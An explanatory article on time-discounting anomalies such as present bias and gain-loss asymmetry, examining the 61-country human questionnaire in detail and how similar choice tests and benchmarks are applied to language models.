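# Present bias, subadditive discounting and delay-speedup asymmetry as tests of behaviour in AI models

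## Choosing between money now and money later

An intertemporal choice is a decision whose costs and benefits fall at different times, such as going to university, giving up cigarettes or paying into a pension. Economists and psychologists mostly study these choices in a simplified form, with two sums of money and two dates. People's answers break the standard economic rule for consistent choice in ways that recur from study to study. Researchers call these patterns anomalies and now look for them in language models, the text-predicting programs behind AI chatbots and assistants.

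A typical question is "Would you rather have $500 now or $550 in 12 months?" This is the American version of the first item in a questionnaire that Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) gave to 13,629 people in 61 countries for *The globalizability of temporal discounting*. The $500 is called the sooner option and the $550 the later option, even when neither payment is immediate, as in a choice between $500 in 12 months and $550 in 24 months.

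### Discounting and the point of indifference

Someone who takes $500 today over $550 in a year values the later payment at less than $500 today. The discount function D(t) gives the fraction of its value that a payment keeps when it is delayed by time t. D(0) is 1, and D(t) normally falls as the delay grows. A respondent who follows this function takes the later payment when 550 × D(12 months) is more than 500, or equivalently when D(12 months) is above 500/550, about 0.909.

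One answer therefore gives only a bound on the value. To find the value, an experimenter has to vary the amounts until the participant is indifferent between the two options. Destefano and Martinez (2010), in *The additive property of the inconsistency degree in intertemporal decision making*, describe the usual laboratory procedure. The delayed sum stays fixed while the immediate sum shrinks from question to question, until the participant would rather wait. The experimenter then runs the series in the opposite direction and averages the two switching points, because the order of the questions can affect the answers. If a participant's average is $480 and the delayed sum is $600 in a year, D(12 months) is 0.8.

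This arithmetic assumes that the value of money is proportional to its amount, and that a payment matters on the day it arrives. The second assumption is doubtful because people may be able to borrow and save. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, trace this objection to Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1928 that anyone able to borrow and lend at a rate r should be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, however they feel about waiting for pleasures. Suppose a person can save at 4 per cent and borrow at 8 per cent. If they take the $500 and bank it, they have $520 after a year. If they choose the $550 and borrow $500 today, they can spend the $500 now, repay $540 in a year and keep $10. So they should choose the later payment even if they are desperate to spend the money tonight. People who take the $500 anyway may have no access to credit, may distrust the promise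 of later payment, or may not do the calculation.

### Three formulas

Exponential discounting takes off the same proportion for every equal stretch of time:

D(t) = δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1.

Some authors write the same curve as 1/(1 + ρ)^t or e^(−kt). It is compound interest run backwards. Hyperbolic discounting has the form

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

so that a payment loses a large proportion of its value early in the delay and a smaller proportion of what remains later on. Quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting puts a single extra penalty, β, on everything that is not immediate and is exponential after that:

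D(0) = 1, and D(t) = β × δ^t for every later date.

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced this last form in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next. David Laibson's work in the 1990s made it popular as a model of a single person's choices.

The table gives all three with time in years. Its parameters are illustrative, picked so that the curves nearly meet at 12 months.

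| Formula | Now | 12 months | 24 months | Share kept over the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.90 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.900 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.105 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.95, δ = 0.95 | 1 | 0.903 | 0.857 | 0.950 |

The opening question does not distinguish the three discounters. They value $550 in a year at $495, $498 and $496 today, so all three take the $500. If both payments come a year later, the threshold is still 0.909, but it applies to the last column. The exponential discounter still takes the sooner payment, while the other two wait for the $550.

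In the hyperbolic row, the switch happens with these amounts only if k lies between 0.10 and about 0.11. At k = 0.2 a hyperbolic discounter takes the sooner option both times, and at k = 0.05 the later option both times. A respondent can thus discount hyperbolically and still answer both questions as an exponential discounter would.

### The consistency rule

The second and third discounters broke a rule called stationarity. As Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) describe it in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, their review of the field, delaying or bringing forward two dated outcomes by the same amount of time should not change which one a person prefers. Exponential discounting obeys this rule because D(t + 1)/D(t) equals δ whatever t is, so only the gap between the two dates matters, not their distance from today.

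Stationarity is easy to confuse with time consistency, which means keeping to one's plans. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates these two properties from a third, time invariance. Stationarity concerns choices that a person makes at one moment about different dates. Time consistency concerns choices made at different moments about the same dates, such as whether someone who in January picks the larger payment for next year still wants it when next year comes. Time invariance means that preferences do not change with the calendar date. Any two of these properties imply the third, so a reversal on a questionnaire predicts an abandoned plan only if time invariance holds.

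Halevy's experiments suggest that stationarity and time consistency often do not occur together. Students in Vancouver chose between payments a week apart, then chose again four or five weeks later. More than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the students who changed their minds had also shown stationary preferences. A questionnaire completed in one sitting tests stationarity but provides little evidence about time consistency or time invariance.

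### Impatience is not an anomaly

Imagine two respondents, Ruth and Omar. Ruth chooses $500 now over $550 in 12 months, and $500 in 12 months over $550 in 24 months. She would still choose the sooner option if the later amount rose to $700. Omar also chooses $500 now over $550 in 12 months, but when both dates are a year later, he prefers to wait for the $550.

Ruth is very impatient but consistent. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.5 would give the same answers. Omar may be far more patient than Ruth overall, but no exponential discounter could give both of his answers. He shows present bias, because he chooses the sooner option when it is immediate but the later one when both dates are in the future. A single answer can hint at how impatient someone is, but an anomaly such as present bias can only appear across two or more answers.

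Destefano and Martinez make the same distinction with calculus. They measure impulsivity by the discount rate, I = −D′(t)/D(t), and inconsistency by how fast that rate changes, dI/dt. For an exponential discounter, I is constant, so dI/dt is zero even if I is large. For a hyperbolic discounter, I = k/(1 + kt) and dI/dt = −I². With the table's k of 0.105, the rate falls from 10.5 per cent a year at the start to 9.5 per cent after one year.

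Consistency like Ruth's doesn't prove much, though. Someone who always picks the earlier date, whatever the amounts, will pass every test of stationarity, and so will someone who always picks the larger amount.

An anomaly is not necessarily a mistake. Frederick and colleagues think it unclear whether any of these anomalies should count as errors, and they observe that people who are shown the pattern in their own choices generally do not regard it as one. Ericson and Laibson prefer the phrase "present-focused preferences" because they think the word "bias" prejudges whether the behaviour is a mistake. There are good reasons to answer as Omar did. Money in hand is certain, while any promised payment might fail to arrive, so a person can logically give immediate cash special treatment.

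### How the rule became a standard, and the anomalies a list

Paul Samuelson set out the exponential model in 1937, in a five-page article that *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* describes as chiefly an attempt to measure utility. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of this kind, but economists adopted the model anyway, which Frederick and colleagues attribute to its simplicity and its similarity to compound interest. The first serious challenge was theoretical. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) proved that a person who is free to revise a spending plan will keep to it only if they discount all future dates at one constant rate, and he saw no general reason why anyone should. Data followed in 1981, when Richard Thaler asked people what later sum would be as good as $15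 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. In *Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1992) listed the known violations, following the example of an existing list for choices under risk, and proposed a theory to account for them. The 61-country questionnaire takes four of its five anomalies from their list.

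### Putting the question to a language model

A language model asked whether it would prefer money now or later may well reply with general financial advice, so experimenters instruct it to choose. The prompt in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a comparison of reasoning models with human judgment, includes the instruction "Choose exactly ONE option" and another to weigh the payoff of waiting against the wait. The second instruction is not entirely neutral, since it calls for deliberation that a human respondent might skip. The smaller payment varies and is always due today, while the larger, later one is about $25, $55 or $85. The study measures the share of trials in which the model picks the later option. This design can measure impatience and how it varies with the delay, but a direct test of stationarity needs trials in which both dates move.

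*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler format. Many of its prompts offer just two options, A and B, and its main model, the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, answers without first writing out any reasoning. The model therefore gives its choice in a single token, the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step.

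What happens at that step matters for any test of consistency. The model computes a score for every token it could write next. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called the sampling temperature, T, divides the scores before the conversion. If only the two answer tokens are in play, with scores s_later and s_sooner, then

P(later) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s_later − s_sooner)/T)).

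Suppose a model picks the later option with probability 0.70 at a temperature (T) of 1. The probability rises to about 0.84 at T = 0.5 and falls to about 0.60 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so a preference of 51 to 49 looks the same as one of 99 to 1. At T = 1, by contrast, a model that favours the sooner option 70 to 30 on both the immediate and the postponed question is stationary, but it will give Omar's answers by chance in 21 per cent of single runs (0.7 × 0.3). When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the temperature also affects every token of the reasoning, and the simple formula no longer gives the probability of the final choice.

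People's choices are also noisy. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* (Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis, 2023) describes them with a curve of the same logistic shape, in which the chance of choosing the later option rises with the difference in discounted value, and a parameter σ sets how steeply. Researchers have to estimate σ from a person's answers, but they can often set a model's temperature T directly. A model's scores also may not track discounted value at all, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the hyperbolic curve usually used for humans fits language models.

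### What the answer might express

A person who picks the $500 presumably wants it. A language model has nothing to spend the money on and doesn't have to wait a year, so its answer can be interpreted in at least three ways.

A model's choice between money now and money later may express its own disposition to favour early or late results. That disposition would also show when the model acts on someone's behalf, for example when it chooses between a quick patch and a slower, sounder repair of a program. Rios-Sialer and colleagues explore this possibility by looking for the internal components on which such a preference depends. They also find the preference unstable across contexts, so it is risky to infer a general disposition from a question about $500.

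The model's answer may instead imitate how people answer. Models learn from human-written text, including accounts of people being impatient and, very likely, textbook descriptions of these same experiments. A model that imitates a typical respondent well should reverse its preferences about as often as people do.

The model may instead be giving advice, as assistants mostly do when someone asks about money. Good advice here is much like Ramsey's argument that the person should compare 10 per cent with the going interest rate and, if credit is available, take the $550, whether the wait starts today or next year.

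The same pair of answers is judged differently under each reading. Omar's reversal would be a success for a model imitating a person, but a fault in a model advising one, unless something in the user's circumstances justified it. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) touches on all three readings. The reasoning models in the study, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt was future-oriented, but adapted only partially to the identity or country it specified. Models that reasoned correctly about time orientation also leaned towards the future when they decided for themselves as AI systems. The role a prompt assigns is therefore part of the question, and if the prompt doesn't assign one, the model has to supply it.

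## The human questionnaire and how its questions depend on each other

Ruggeri and colleagues test for five anomalies with 10 to 13 questions about money, each a choice between two options. Six to nine questions form three ladders, short series in which the later amount goes up or down depending on the participant's last answer. The other four reuse an amount from the first ladder. Two people can therefore see different amounts in the same question, and an answer to one of the last four questions is hard to interpret without the person's answers on the first ladder.

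### Three ladders

The first ladder offers gains worth about a tenth of an average household's monthly income in the participant's country, which came to $500 in the United States. It starts with a choice between $500 now and $550 in 12 months. Participants who take the $500 are next offered $600 for waiting, and those who still take the $500 are offered $750. Participants who choose to wait for the $550 are next offered $510 for waiting, and those who still wait are offered $505. The ladder ends when a participant switches between taking the $500 and waiting, so it takes two or three questions.

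The second ladder turns the same amounts into payments. Participants first choose between paying $500 now and paying $550 in 12 months. If they postpone, the later bill rises to $600 and then $750. If they pay at once, it falls to $510 and then $505. The third ladder returns to gains but multiplies everything by ten, starting from $5,000 now or $5,500 in 12 months. (One of its amounts appears as $5,010 in the supplement, probably a misprint for $5,100.)

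The amounts in other countries kept the same proportions but were based on local incomes rather than exchange rates. The researchers used round numbers because participants who saw a figure such as 500 beside one such as 483.33 might suspect a trick or think there was a correct answer. They explain this in their replies to reviewers, published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2022).

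### The carried value

Suppose that Omar, the earlier example of present bias, refuses $550 but accepts $600. He then requires a return of between 10 and 20 per cent for waiting a year, and $600 becomes his carried value. His last four questions are:

- $500 in 12 months or $600 in 24 months (present bias);
- $500 now or $700 in 24 months (subadditivity);
- $500 now, or an additional $100 for waiting 12 months (delay);
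- $600 in 12 months, or $100 less to have the money now (speedup).

The $700 comes from doubling the extra $100 because the wait is twice as long. Compounding 20 per cent over two years would give $720.

Everyone answered the first two of these questions in the order shown. Next came either the delay or the speedup question, chosen at random, then two general questions about choice and risk, and then whichever of the delay and speedup questions remained. The 2021 preprint by Ruggeri and colleagues describes a random order for all four questions, but they told a reviewer that they had considered this and given it up, because the amounts depended on earlier answers and small faults kept appearing in different countries' versions. They also pointed to a similar study of theirs that found no order effects.

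The article defines the carried value as "the largest value at which the participants chose the delayed option", but Ruggeri and colleagues must have meant the smallest, which is the closest to the point of indifference. The two definitions give the same value for Omar, who accepted only one amount, but different values for a patient participant who accepts $550, $510 and $505. Read literally, the article's definition would have this participant carry $550, and nobody could carry less, since nobody sees $510 without first accepting $550. Yet the supplement lists $505 and $510 among the amounts that the later questions can contain.

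The table follows this reading. Its last two columns give the later amount in the present-bias question (12 or 24 months) and the subadditivity question (now or 24 months).

| Answers on the first ladder | Return required for a year's wait | Carried value | 12 or 24 months | Now or 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts $550, $510 and $505 | 1% or less | $505 | $505 | $510 |
| Accepts $550 and $510, refuses $505 | 1–2% | $510 | $510 | $520 |
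| Accepts $550, refuses $510 | 2–10% | $550 | $550 | $600 |
| Refuses $550, accepts $600 | 10–20% | $600 | $600 | $700 |
| Refuses $550 and $600, accepts $750 | 20–50% | $750 | $750 | $1,000 |
| Refuses $550, $600 and $750 | Over 50% | No rule given | No rule given | No rule given |

Ruth, the very impatient but consistent respondent, belongs in the bottom row. With δ = 0.5, she values $750 in a year at $375 today, so she refuses every offer on the ladder and has no accepted amount to carry forward. Neither the article nor the supplement explains what she would see next, but the supplement lists nothing above $750 for the present-bias question, so she most likely sees $750 again.

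The gap affects many people. Ruggeri and colleagues score each ladder from 0, for someone who always takes the later gain, to 5, for someone who always takes the sooner one. The average score on the first ladder was 3.6 overall and 4.8 in Lebanon. For the average to be that high, at least three-quarters of the Lebanese participants must have refused every later amount.

The carried value also determines which inconsistencies can appear. At $550 Omar shows present bias, but at $600 he waits both times and looks consistent. Because he has already accepted $600 on the ladder, he could contradict himself in the postponed question only by taking the $500, which is the opposite of present bias. In the speedup question, he could contradict the ladder only by giving up $100 to have the money now, whereas the anomaly is refusing to give it up. Ruth could show either anomaly in the expected direction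 if she carried $750, because she has refused that amount.

The article's example of present bias uses $550, which the person in the example has refused, but its description of the procedure carries forward $600, which the person has accepted. Ruggeri and colleagues do not specify which combinations of answers they counted as present bias. Anyone repeating the test, with people or with a language model, has to decide which combinations to count before comparing rates.

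### Two anomalies that come from the ladders alone

The magnitude effect is a greater willingness to wait when the sums are larger but in the same proportion. A participant shows it by choosing $500 now over $550 in 12 months, but $5,500 in 12 months over $5,000 now. If value is proportional to amount, the first choice requires D(12 months) to be below 0.909 and the second requires it to be above 0.909, so no single discount function fits both. On the 0 to 5 scale, participants averaged 3.6 for the smaller gains and 2.9 for the larger ones.

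This effect may not have much to do with time. The calculation is wrong if an extra $500 matters more than ten times as much to someone as an extra $50, and many people may feel that $50 is not worth the trouble of waiting, even if they would wait for $500. The third ladder also always came after the first, so the design cannot separate the effect of the size of the sums from the effect of practice with the questions.

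Gain-loss asymmetry means that people discount gains more heavily than losses. The article's example is someone who would rather receive $500 now than $550 in 12 months, but would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in 12 months. The first preference implies that D(12 months) is below 0.909. If the person discounted losses at the same rate, paying $550 in a year would seem less bad than paying $500 today, so they should prefer to pay later.

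Most participants were not inclined to postpone payments. Their average score on the payments ladder was only 1.5, where 5 means postponing at every price. Some may simply dislike owing money, which is a good reason to pay early. Others may have chosen "now" without much thought. Tests of stationarity cannot detect that habit, but it produces gain-loss asymmetry when the questions are about payments. The payments ladder can therefore reveal signs of the habit, but cannot distinguish it from a dislike of debt.

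National averages show how differently people can treat gains and payments. Participants in Argentina averaged 4.4 for gains and 3.6 for payments, so they wanted to receive early and pay late, which makes sense where prices rise quickly. Lebanese participants also wanted their gains at once, but they averaged only 1.6 for payments. Gain-loss asymmetry appeared in 67 per cent of them, the highest rate of any country.

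### How many people showed each anomaly

The article gives rates for only three of the five anomalies. The supplement gives all five, worldwide and by country.

| Anomaly | Article | Supplement, all participants | Supplement, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | not given | 15% | 15% |
| Magnitude effect | 13.8% | 20% | 18% |
| Delay-speedup asymmetry | not given | 29% | 34% |
| Gain-loss asymmetry | 40.1% | 39% | 35% |
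| Subadditivity | 10.7% | 9% | 13% |

The figures in the first column come from a meta-analysis that pools the countries, so they may differ slightly from those in the supplement. The gap for the magnitude effect is too large to explain this way. In the supplement, the unweighted average of the national rates is about 21 per cent for the magnitude effect (61 countries) and 13.8 per cent for present bias (60 countries). The article has probably given the present-bias figure for the magnitude effect by mistake.

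New Zealand's rate of subadditivity also differs between the two sources, at 20.7 per cent in the article and 16 per cent in the supplement. The worldwide rate is low in both, which Ruggeri and colleagues attribute to stricter criteria. Subadditivity involves comparing three intervals, while each of the other anomalies needs only two conflicting answers.

The delay-speedup rate depends on a late change of method. Ruggeri and colleagues originally planned to compare the delay question with the speedup question, but the two were so alike that few people answered them differently. They therefore dropped the delay question from the calculation and compared the speedup question with the first ladder. They report that the change did not significantly affect the outcome but made the measure more sensitive. The 29 per cent is best read as the rate for this comparison.

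Overall, 54 per cent of participants showed at least one anomaly, 33 per cent showed several and 2 per cent showed four. These counts leave out subadditivity, because a person cannot be scored as showing both subadditivity and present bias. In 13 of the 61 countries, including Japan, Italy and South Korea, more than half of the participants showed none of the four anomalies. The article's conclusion that people in all regions are more likely than not to show an anomaly is therefore too strong.

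The anomalies also tend to occur in the same people. If the four occurred independently at the supplement's rates, about 29 per cent of participants would show none and 43 per cent exactly one, but the actual figures were 46 and 20 per cent. Some people may be less consistent than others, but the questionnaire's design probably contributes too, because all four anomalies depend on a comparison with the first ladder. One careless answer there can produce several anomalies at once. A participant who meant to hold out for $750 but accepted $600 by mistake will seem to contradict that choice repeatedly.

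Strong impatience makes most of the anomalies less common, because people who always take the sooner gain have few opportunities to be inconsistent. Only 9 per cent of Lebanese participants showed the magnitude effect, as would be expected when most of them had already refused every later gain on the first ladder. Present bias appeared in 26 per cent of participants in Germany, where people were fairly patient, and in 6 per cent in Argentina.

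Argentina also had the highest mean discounting score, at 14.1. The score runs from 0 to 19 and totals a participant's preferences for early gains and late payments. The worldwide mean was 10.3, and the lowest country mean was Japan's, at 7.1. The preprint gives a worldwide mean of 11.3 because the scoring code added a point to every participant's score, which the team discovered while responding to a reviewer who could not run the code. The supplement also gives the United States a mean of 14.1, but this seems to be an uncorrected error. American participants averaged a total of 6.8 on the three ladders, and the other four questions can add at most 4, which would put the mean no higher than 10.8, so the 14.1 figure is not usable as a human baseline.

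Nationality explained up to 20 per cent of the variation in scores but only 2 to 8 per cent in individual anomalies, so a country's average is a poor predictor of how any one resident will answer.

### Hypothetical money and a filtered sample

No participant received the amounts they chose. Ruggeri and colleagues cite evidence that hypothetical choices resemble real ones, but one reviewer in the Nature Human Behaviour review file objected that countries might differ in how people report their preferences rather than in the preferences themselves. Most of the Japanese participants received a fee that did not depend on their answers, so a comparison between paid and unpaid participants, which found little difference, does not show whether people would choose differently if they received the amounts they chose.

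The team recruited participants online, partly by posting in news comment sections, forums and sports fan groups. Participants were 34 years old on average, and 72 per cent had a bachelor's degree or higher. National samples ranged from 55 people in Moldova to 665 in Canada. The 61 countries hold about 76 per cent of the world's population, but the participants are not representative of that population.

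The data exclude nearly half of the original 25,877 responses. Of these, 9,434 had not completed enough of the survey, 5,870 had answered too quickly, and 6,141 had failed an attention check, with some failing on more than one count. The attention check was a choice between receiving a tenth of a month's income now and paying the same sum in a year. The team acknowledged that a person clicking at random has an even chance of passing it, and relied on the speed limit to catch the rest. The human rates therefore describe people who finished the survey and answered at least one easy question sensibly. They may understate how often an unselected group would contradict itself.

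Researchers can also easily make mistakes when setting up questions that depend on earlier answers. In Georgia, 34 people saw an incorrect amount at the third step of the first ladder, and the team filled in their answers by random sampling from the other Georgian participants. In Estonia, a mistake in the present-bias and subadditivity questions made it impossible to calculate either rate for 394 people.

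Ruggeri and colleagues deliberately kept the ladders short, giving up precision about where each person switches in order to show that several anomalies exist in many countries. In the table of carried values, someone who would wait a year for as little as $610 and someone who would wait only for $740 or more both carry $750, so the same later questions are a close decision for one and an easy one for the other.

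## Present bias: the same wait, now and a year from now

Researchers test for present bias by offering the same two amounts and the same wait at two different times:

- $500 now or $600 in 12 months;
- $500 in 12 months or $600 in 24 months.

Both waits last 12 months, so the length of the interval cannot explain a change of answer. Psychologists usually call such a change the common difference effect. Ballard and colleagues list other names for it, including "immediacy effect", "dynamic inconsistency" and "hyperbolic discounting". Ruggeri and colleagues call it present bias.

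### Why an exponential discounter gives the same answer twice

Let δ be the share of its value that a payment keeps over a year. An exponential discounter compares 500 with 600 × δ in the first question, and 500 × δ with 600 × δ² in the second. The second comparison multiplies both sides of the first by δ, so the same side is larger in both. This person waits both times if δ is above 0.833 (500/600) and takes the sooner payment both times if it is lower. The two choices still match if value is not proportional to amount, because δ cancels whatever the two sums are worth to the person.

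Conversely, if moving both dates never changes any preference, the discount function must be exponential. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) restates this standard result and adds a theorem that relates how much someone violates this condition to how close they are to an exponential discounter.

Lena is a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.9. She values $600 in a year at 600 × 0.8 × 0.9 = $432 today, so she takes the $500 today. When both payments are a year later, she values the $500 at 500 × 0.8 × 0.9 = $360 and the $600 at 600 × 0.8 × 0.9² = $388.80, so she waits for the $600. Her choice changes because β applies only to the later payment in the first question, but to both payments in the second, where it cancels out.

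Lena reverses her choice only if the later amount is between about $556 and $694. She needs at least $694 (500/0.72) to wait from today to month 12, but only $556 (500/0.9) to wait from month 12 to month 24. For $550 she would take the sooner option both times, and for $750 she would wait both times. Dividing the smaller threshold by the larger gives 0.8, which is β. Researchers can estimate β this way if they ask people to name their own thresholds.

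A hyperbolic discounter can also reverse between the first two questions, but only if k is between 0.20 and 0.25. A third question, $500 in 24 months or $600 in 36 months, helps distinguish the two formulas. Lena will answer it as she answered the second question, since neither offers an immediate payment. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.27 takes the sooner option in the first two questions and waits in the third. This person violates stationarity without treating immediate money as special, and the first two questions alone would not show the violation.

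### Four patterns of answers

Two questions with two options each allow four patterns. The last column gives an example of a discounter who would produce each one.

| $500 now or $600 in 12 months | $500 in 12 or $600 in 24 months | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sooner | Sooner | Consistent and impatient | β = 1, δ = 0.8 |
| Later | Later | Consistent and patient | β = 1, δ = 0.9 |
| Sooner | Later | Present bias | β = 0.8, δ = 0.9 |
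| Later | Sooner | Future bias | β = 1.2, δ = 0.8 |

Future bias breaks stationarity just as present bias does. The discounter in the bottom row values $600 in a year at $576 today, so they wait rather than take $500 now. When both payments are pushed back a year, the $500 is worth $480 to them today and the $600 is worth $461, so they choose the $500. Someone might answer this way for an ordinary reason, such as a large bill due in 12 months.

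Such people are not rare. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) measured present bias in 2,058 American adults with three lists of choices. Individual scores ranged from −0.43 to 0.59, with a mean of 0.04 and a median of zero, so at least half of the participants showed either no bias or future bias. In a study that counts only present bias, careless answers will also look like real present bias, because someone who tosses a coin for each answer will show present bias a quarter of the time and future bias equally often.

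### What the 61-country questionnaire can detect

Ruggeri and colleagues take the answer to the first question from the ladder, then ask the postponed question at an amount carried over from it, rather than asking both at a fixed amount. Their article defines the carried amount as the largest for which the participant chose to wait, but the smallest such amount fits the supplement better. The two readings differ only for people who chose to wait for more than one amount, and the same reversals can appear under both.

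Lena is a good test case because her discount function has present bias built in. On the ladder she refuses $550 and $600, which she values at $396 and $432, and accepts $750, which she values at $540. Her postponed question is therefore $500 in 12 months or $750 in 24 months. She values these at $360 and $486, so she waits, as she did on the ladder, and her answers look consistent.

Anyone who accepts an offer on the ladder, as Omar does at $600, can contradict that choice only by taking the $500, which is future bias. The table shows all six paths and gives both amounts where the two readings of the carried value differ.

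| Answers on the ladder | Amount in the postponed question | Reversal that can appear | Amount that could reveal present bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts $550, $510 and $505 | $550 (largest accepted) or $505 (smallest accepted) | Future bias | None on the ladder |
| Accepts $550 and $510, refuses $505 | $550 (largest accepted) or $510 (smallest accepted) | Future bias | $505 |
| Accepts $550, refuses $510 | $550 | Future bias | $510 |
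| Refuses $550, accepts $600 | $600 | Future bias | $550 |
| Refuses $550 and $600, accepts $750 | $750 | Future bias | $600 |
| Refuses every offer | Probably $750 | Present bias | $750 |

If researchers compare answers only at the same amount, present bias can appear only in people who refused every offer. Researchers can fix this by asking the postponed question twice, at the largest amount the participant refused and at the smallest amount they accepted. Lena would then also see $500 in 12 months or $600 in 24 months, and her present bias would show. A weaker bias could still go unnoticed if both of a person's thresholds fell between the same two steps of the ladder.

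The published results do not fit this strict comparison, under which everyone with present bias would score the maximum of 5 on the first ladder. Present bias should then be more common among people with high discounting scores, but Ruggeri and colleagues report the opposite. They also find present bias more often in countries with a higher GDP. In Argentina, the average score on the first ladder was 4.4, so at least 40 per cent of participants must have refused every offer and could therefore have shown the reversal. Yet present bias was much rarer there than in Germany, where participants were more patient.

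Two looser rules would fit better. The team may have counted people who refused $550 at the start and then chose to wait in the postponed question, whatever amount it offered. This would include some consistent people, such as an exponential discounter with δ = 0.85, who refuses $550 but accepts $600 both times. Or the team may have counted people who accepted the carried value on the ladder and then took the $500, which would mislabel future bias as present bias. The second rule is less likely, because the article mentions a separate count of inconsistent answers that match none of the defined anomalies.

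The rule cannot be determined from the article, so the published human rate of 15 per cent may count something else. That makes it a poor baseline for a language model that gives the same amount for both questions.

### The arbitrage objection

The objection that people can borrow and save is especially strong against this test. Someone with access to credit should compare the return from waiting with the market interest rate, and waiting earns 20 per cent in both questions. If Lena can borrow at 10 per cent, she should wait both times, however impatient she is, and her present bias will not show in her answers.

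People who reason this way can still reverse their choices if they expect interest rates to change. Suppose savings earn 25 per cent this year but will probably earn 15 per cent next year. Taking the $500 now and saving it yields $625, more than the $600 from waiting. Next year the same plan would yield only $575, so waiting would be better. In a country where high inflation and interest rates are falling, choices that look like present bias may therefore be financially sound.

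If arbitrage hides present bias for money, the bias should still appear for things that people cannot easily trade. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2022) reviews several careful experiments that found no present bias for money. One of them, by Ned Augenblick and colleagues in 2015, did find it for unpleasant work, as expected if arbitrage hides the bias for money. However, Cheung and colleagues point out that effort has a similar problem. A participant who does a tedious task for the experimenters may skip some housework or study that day, so the task may not reduce their leisure.

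They therefore compared money with food, in an experiment with 697 high-school students from relatively poor backgrounds in Guiyang, China. The rewards were money, healthy food and unhealthy food. In the first week, the students divided rewards between a date one week away and another three weeks after that. A week later, when the earlier reward was available that day, they faced the same decisions again. Each student received the rewards from one of their decisions, chosen at random.

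Students showed present bias for all three rewards, with β estimated at 0.65 for money, 0.69 for healthy food and 0.71 for unhealthy food. At the median, they took 4 per cent more money on the earlier date when they decided on the day than when they decided in advance, compared with 2 per cent more food. Students with stronger present bias for money were more likely to drink alcohol and had lower grades, which suggests that the choices about money reflected real differences between students.

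At β = 0.65, the $500 and $600 pair would detect present bias in everyone patient enough to wait in the postponed question, because even with δ = 1 they would value $600 in a year at only $390 today. But the Guiyang estimates come from decisions made on two different days, so they measure time consistency. A questionnaire given in one sitting tests stationarity, and Halevy's experiments showed that people can satisfy one without the other.

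These results count against the idea that money can never reveal present bias. They do not show that arbitrage is unimportant, because 16-year-olds from poor families probably have too little access to credit to trade in the way the objection assumes. Cheung and colleagues suggest another reason why earlier studies found no present bias: students at leading universities may have few problems with self-control. The evidence for this is mixed. They cite several studies that found present bias for money in developing countries, but also one of low-income Guatemalans that did not. They also cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Taisuke Imai and colleagues in which university students tended to show stronger present bias than the general population. However, most of the student studies took place in laboratories and the others in the field, so the difference could partly reflect the setting.

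A language model has no savings account, so arbitrage can affect its answers only as a calculation. If the model compares 20 per cent with a typical interest rate and chooses to wait both times, it has applied financial knowledge consistently. Its answers provide little evidence about how it would weigh early results against later ones where no interest rate applies.

### The paired test in models from 2023 and 2024

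Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models from eight developers on a version of the pair. Hyperbolic discounting was one of 30 biases in their benchmark. In the control prompt, the model chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one after a delay. In the treatment prompt, both rewards move into the future by a period much longer than that delay. The model shows the bias if it prefers the smaller reward in the control and the larger one in the treatment.

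The researchers wrote a template for each bias, and GPT-4o filled in the details to suit 200 management scenarios, with five test cases per scenario. This gave 1,000 pairs of prompts for hyperbolic discounting. The models answered each prompt in a separate conversation, at a temperature of zero, and could reason before choosing. They answered on a seven-point scale, which the researchers reversed in a random half of the tests in case a model favoured one end.

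Scores for each bias can range from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's do, and a model that answered at random scored zero. The average score for hyperbolic discounting was 0.24. The table gives the scores of ten of the models.

| Model | Hyperbolic discounting score |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.38 |
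| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.00 |

No model had a negative average, so none was future-biased overall. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. GPT-4o showed more present bias than its smaller version, and the largest Llama showed more than the 8B model. Llama 3.2 1B's score of zero probably reflects poor comprehension, because the model failed to choose any option in a third of the tests across the whole benchmark.

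The benchmark's usual formula divides the difference between the two answers by the larger one, so an average of 0.24 does not mean that models reversed their preference in 24 per cent of the tests. On a scale where 7 means a strong preference for the sooner option, 4 means indifference and 1 means a strong preference for the later option, a model that moves from 7 to 5 scores 0.29, although it still prefers the sooner option.

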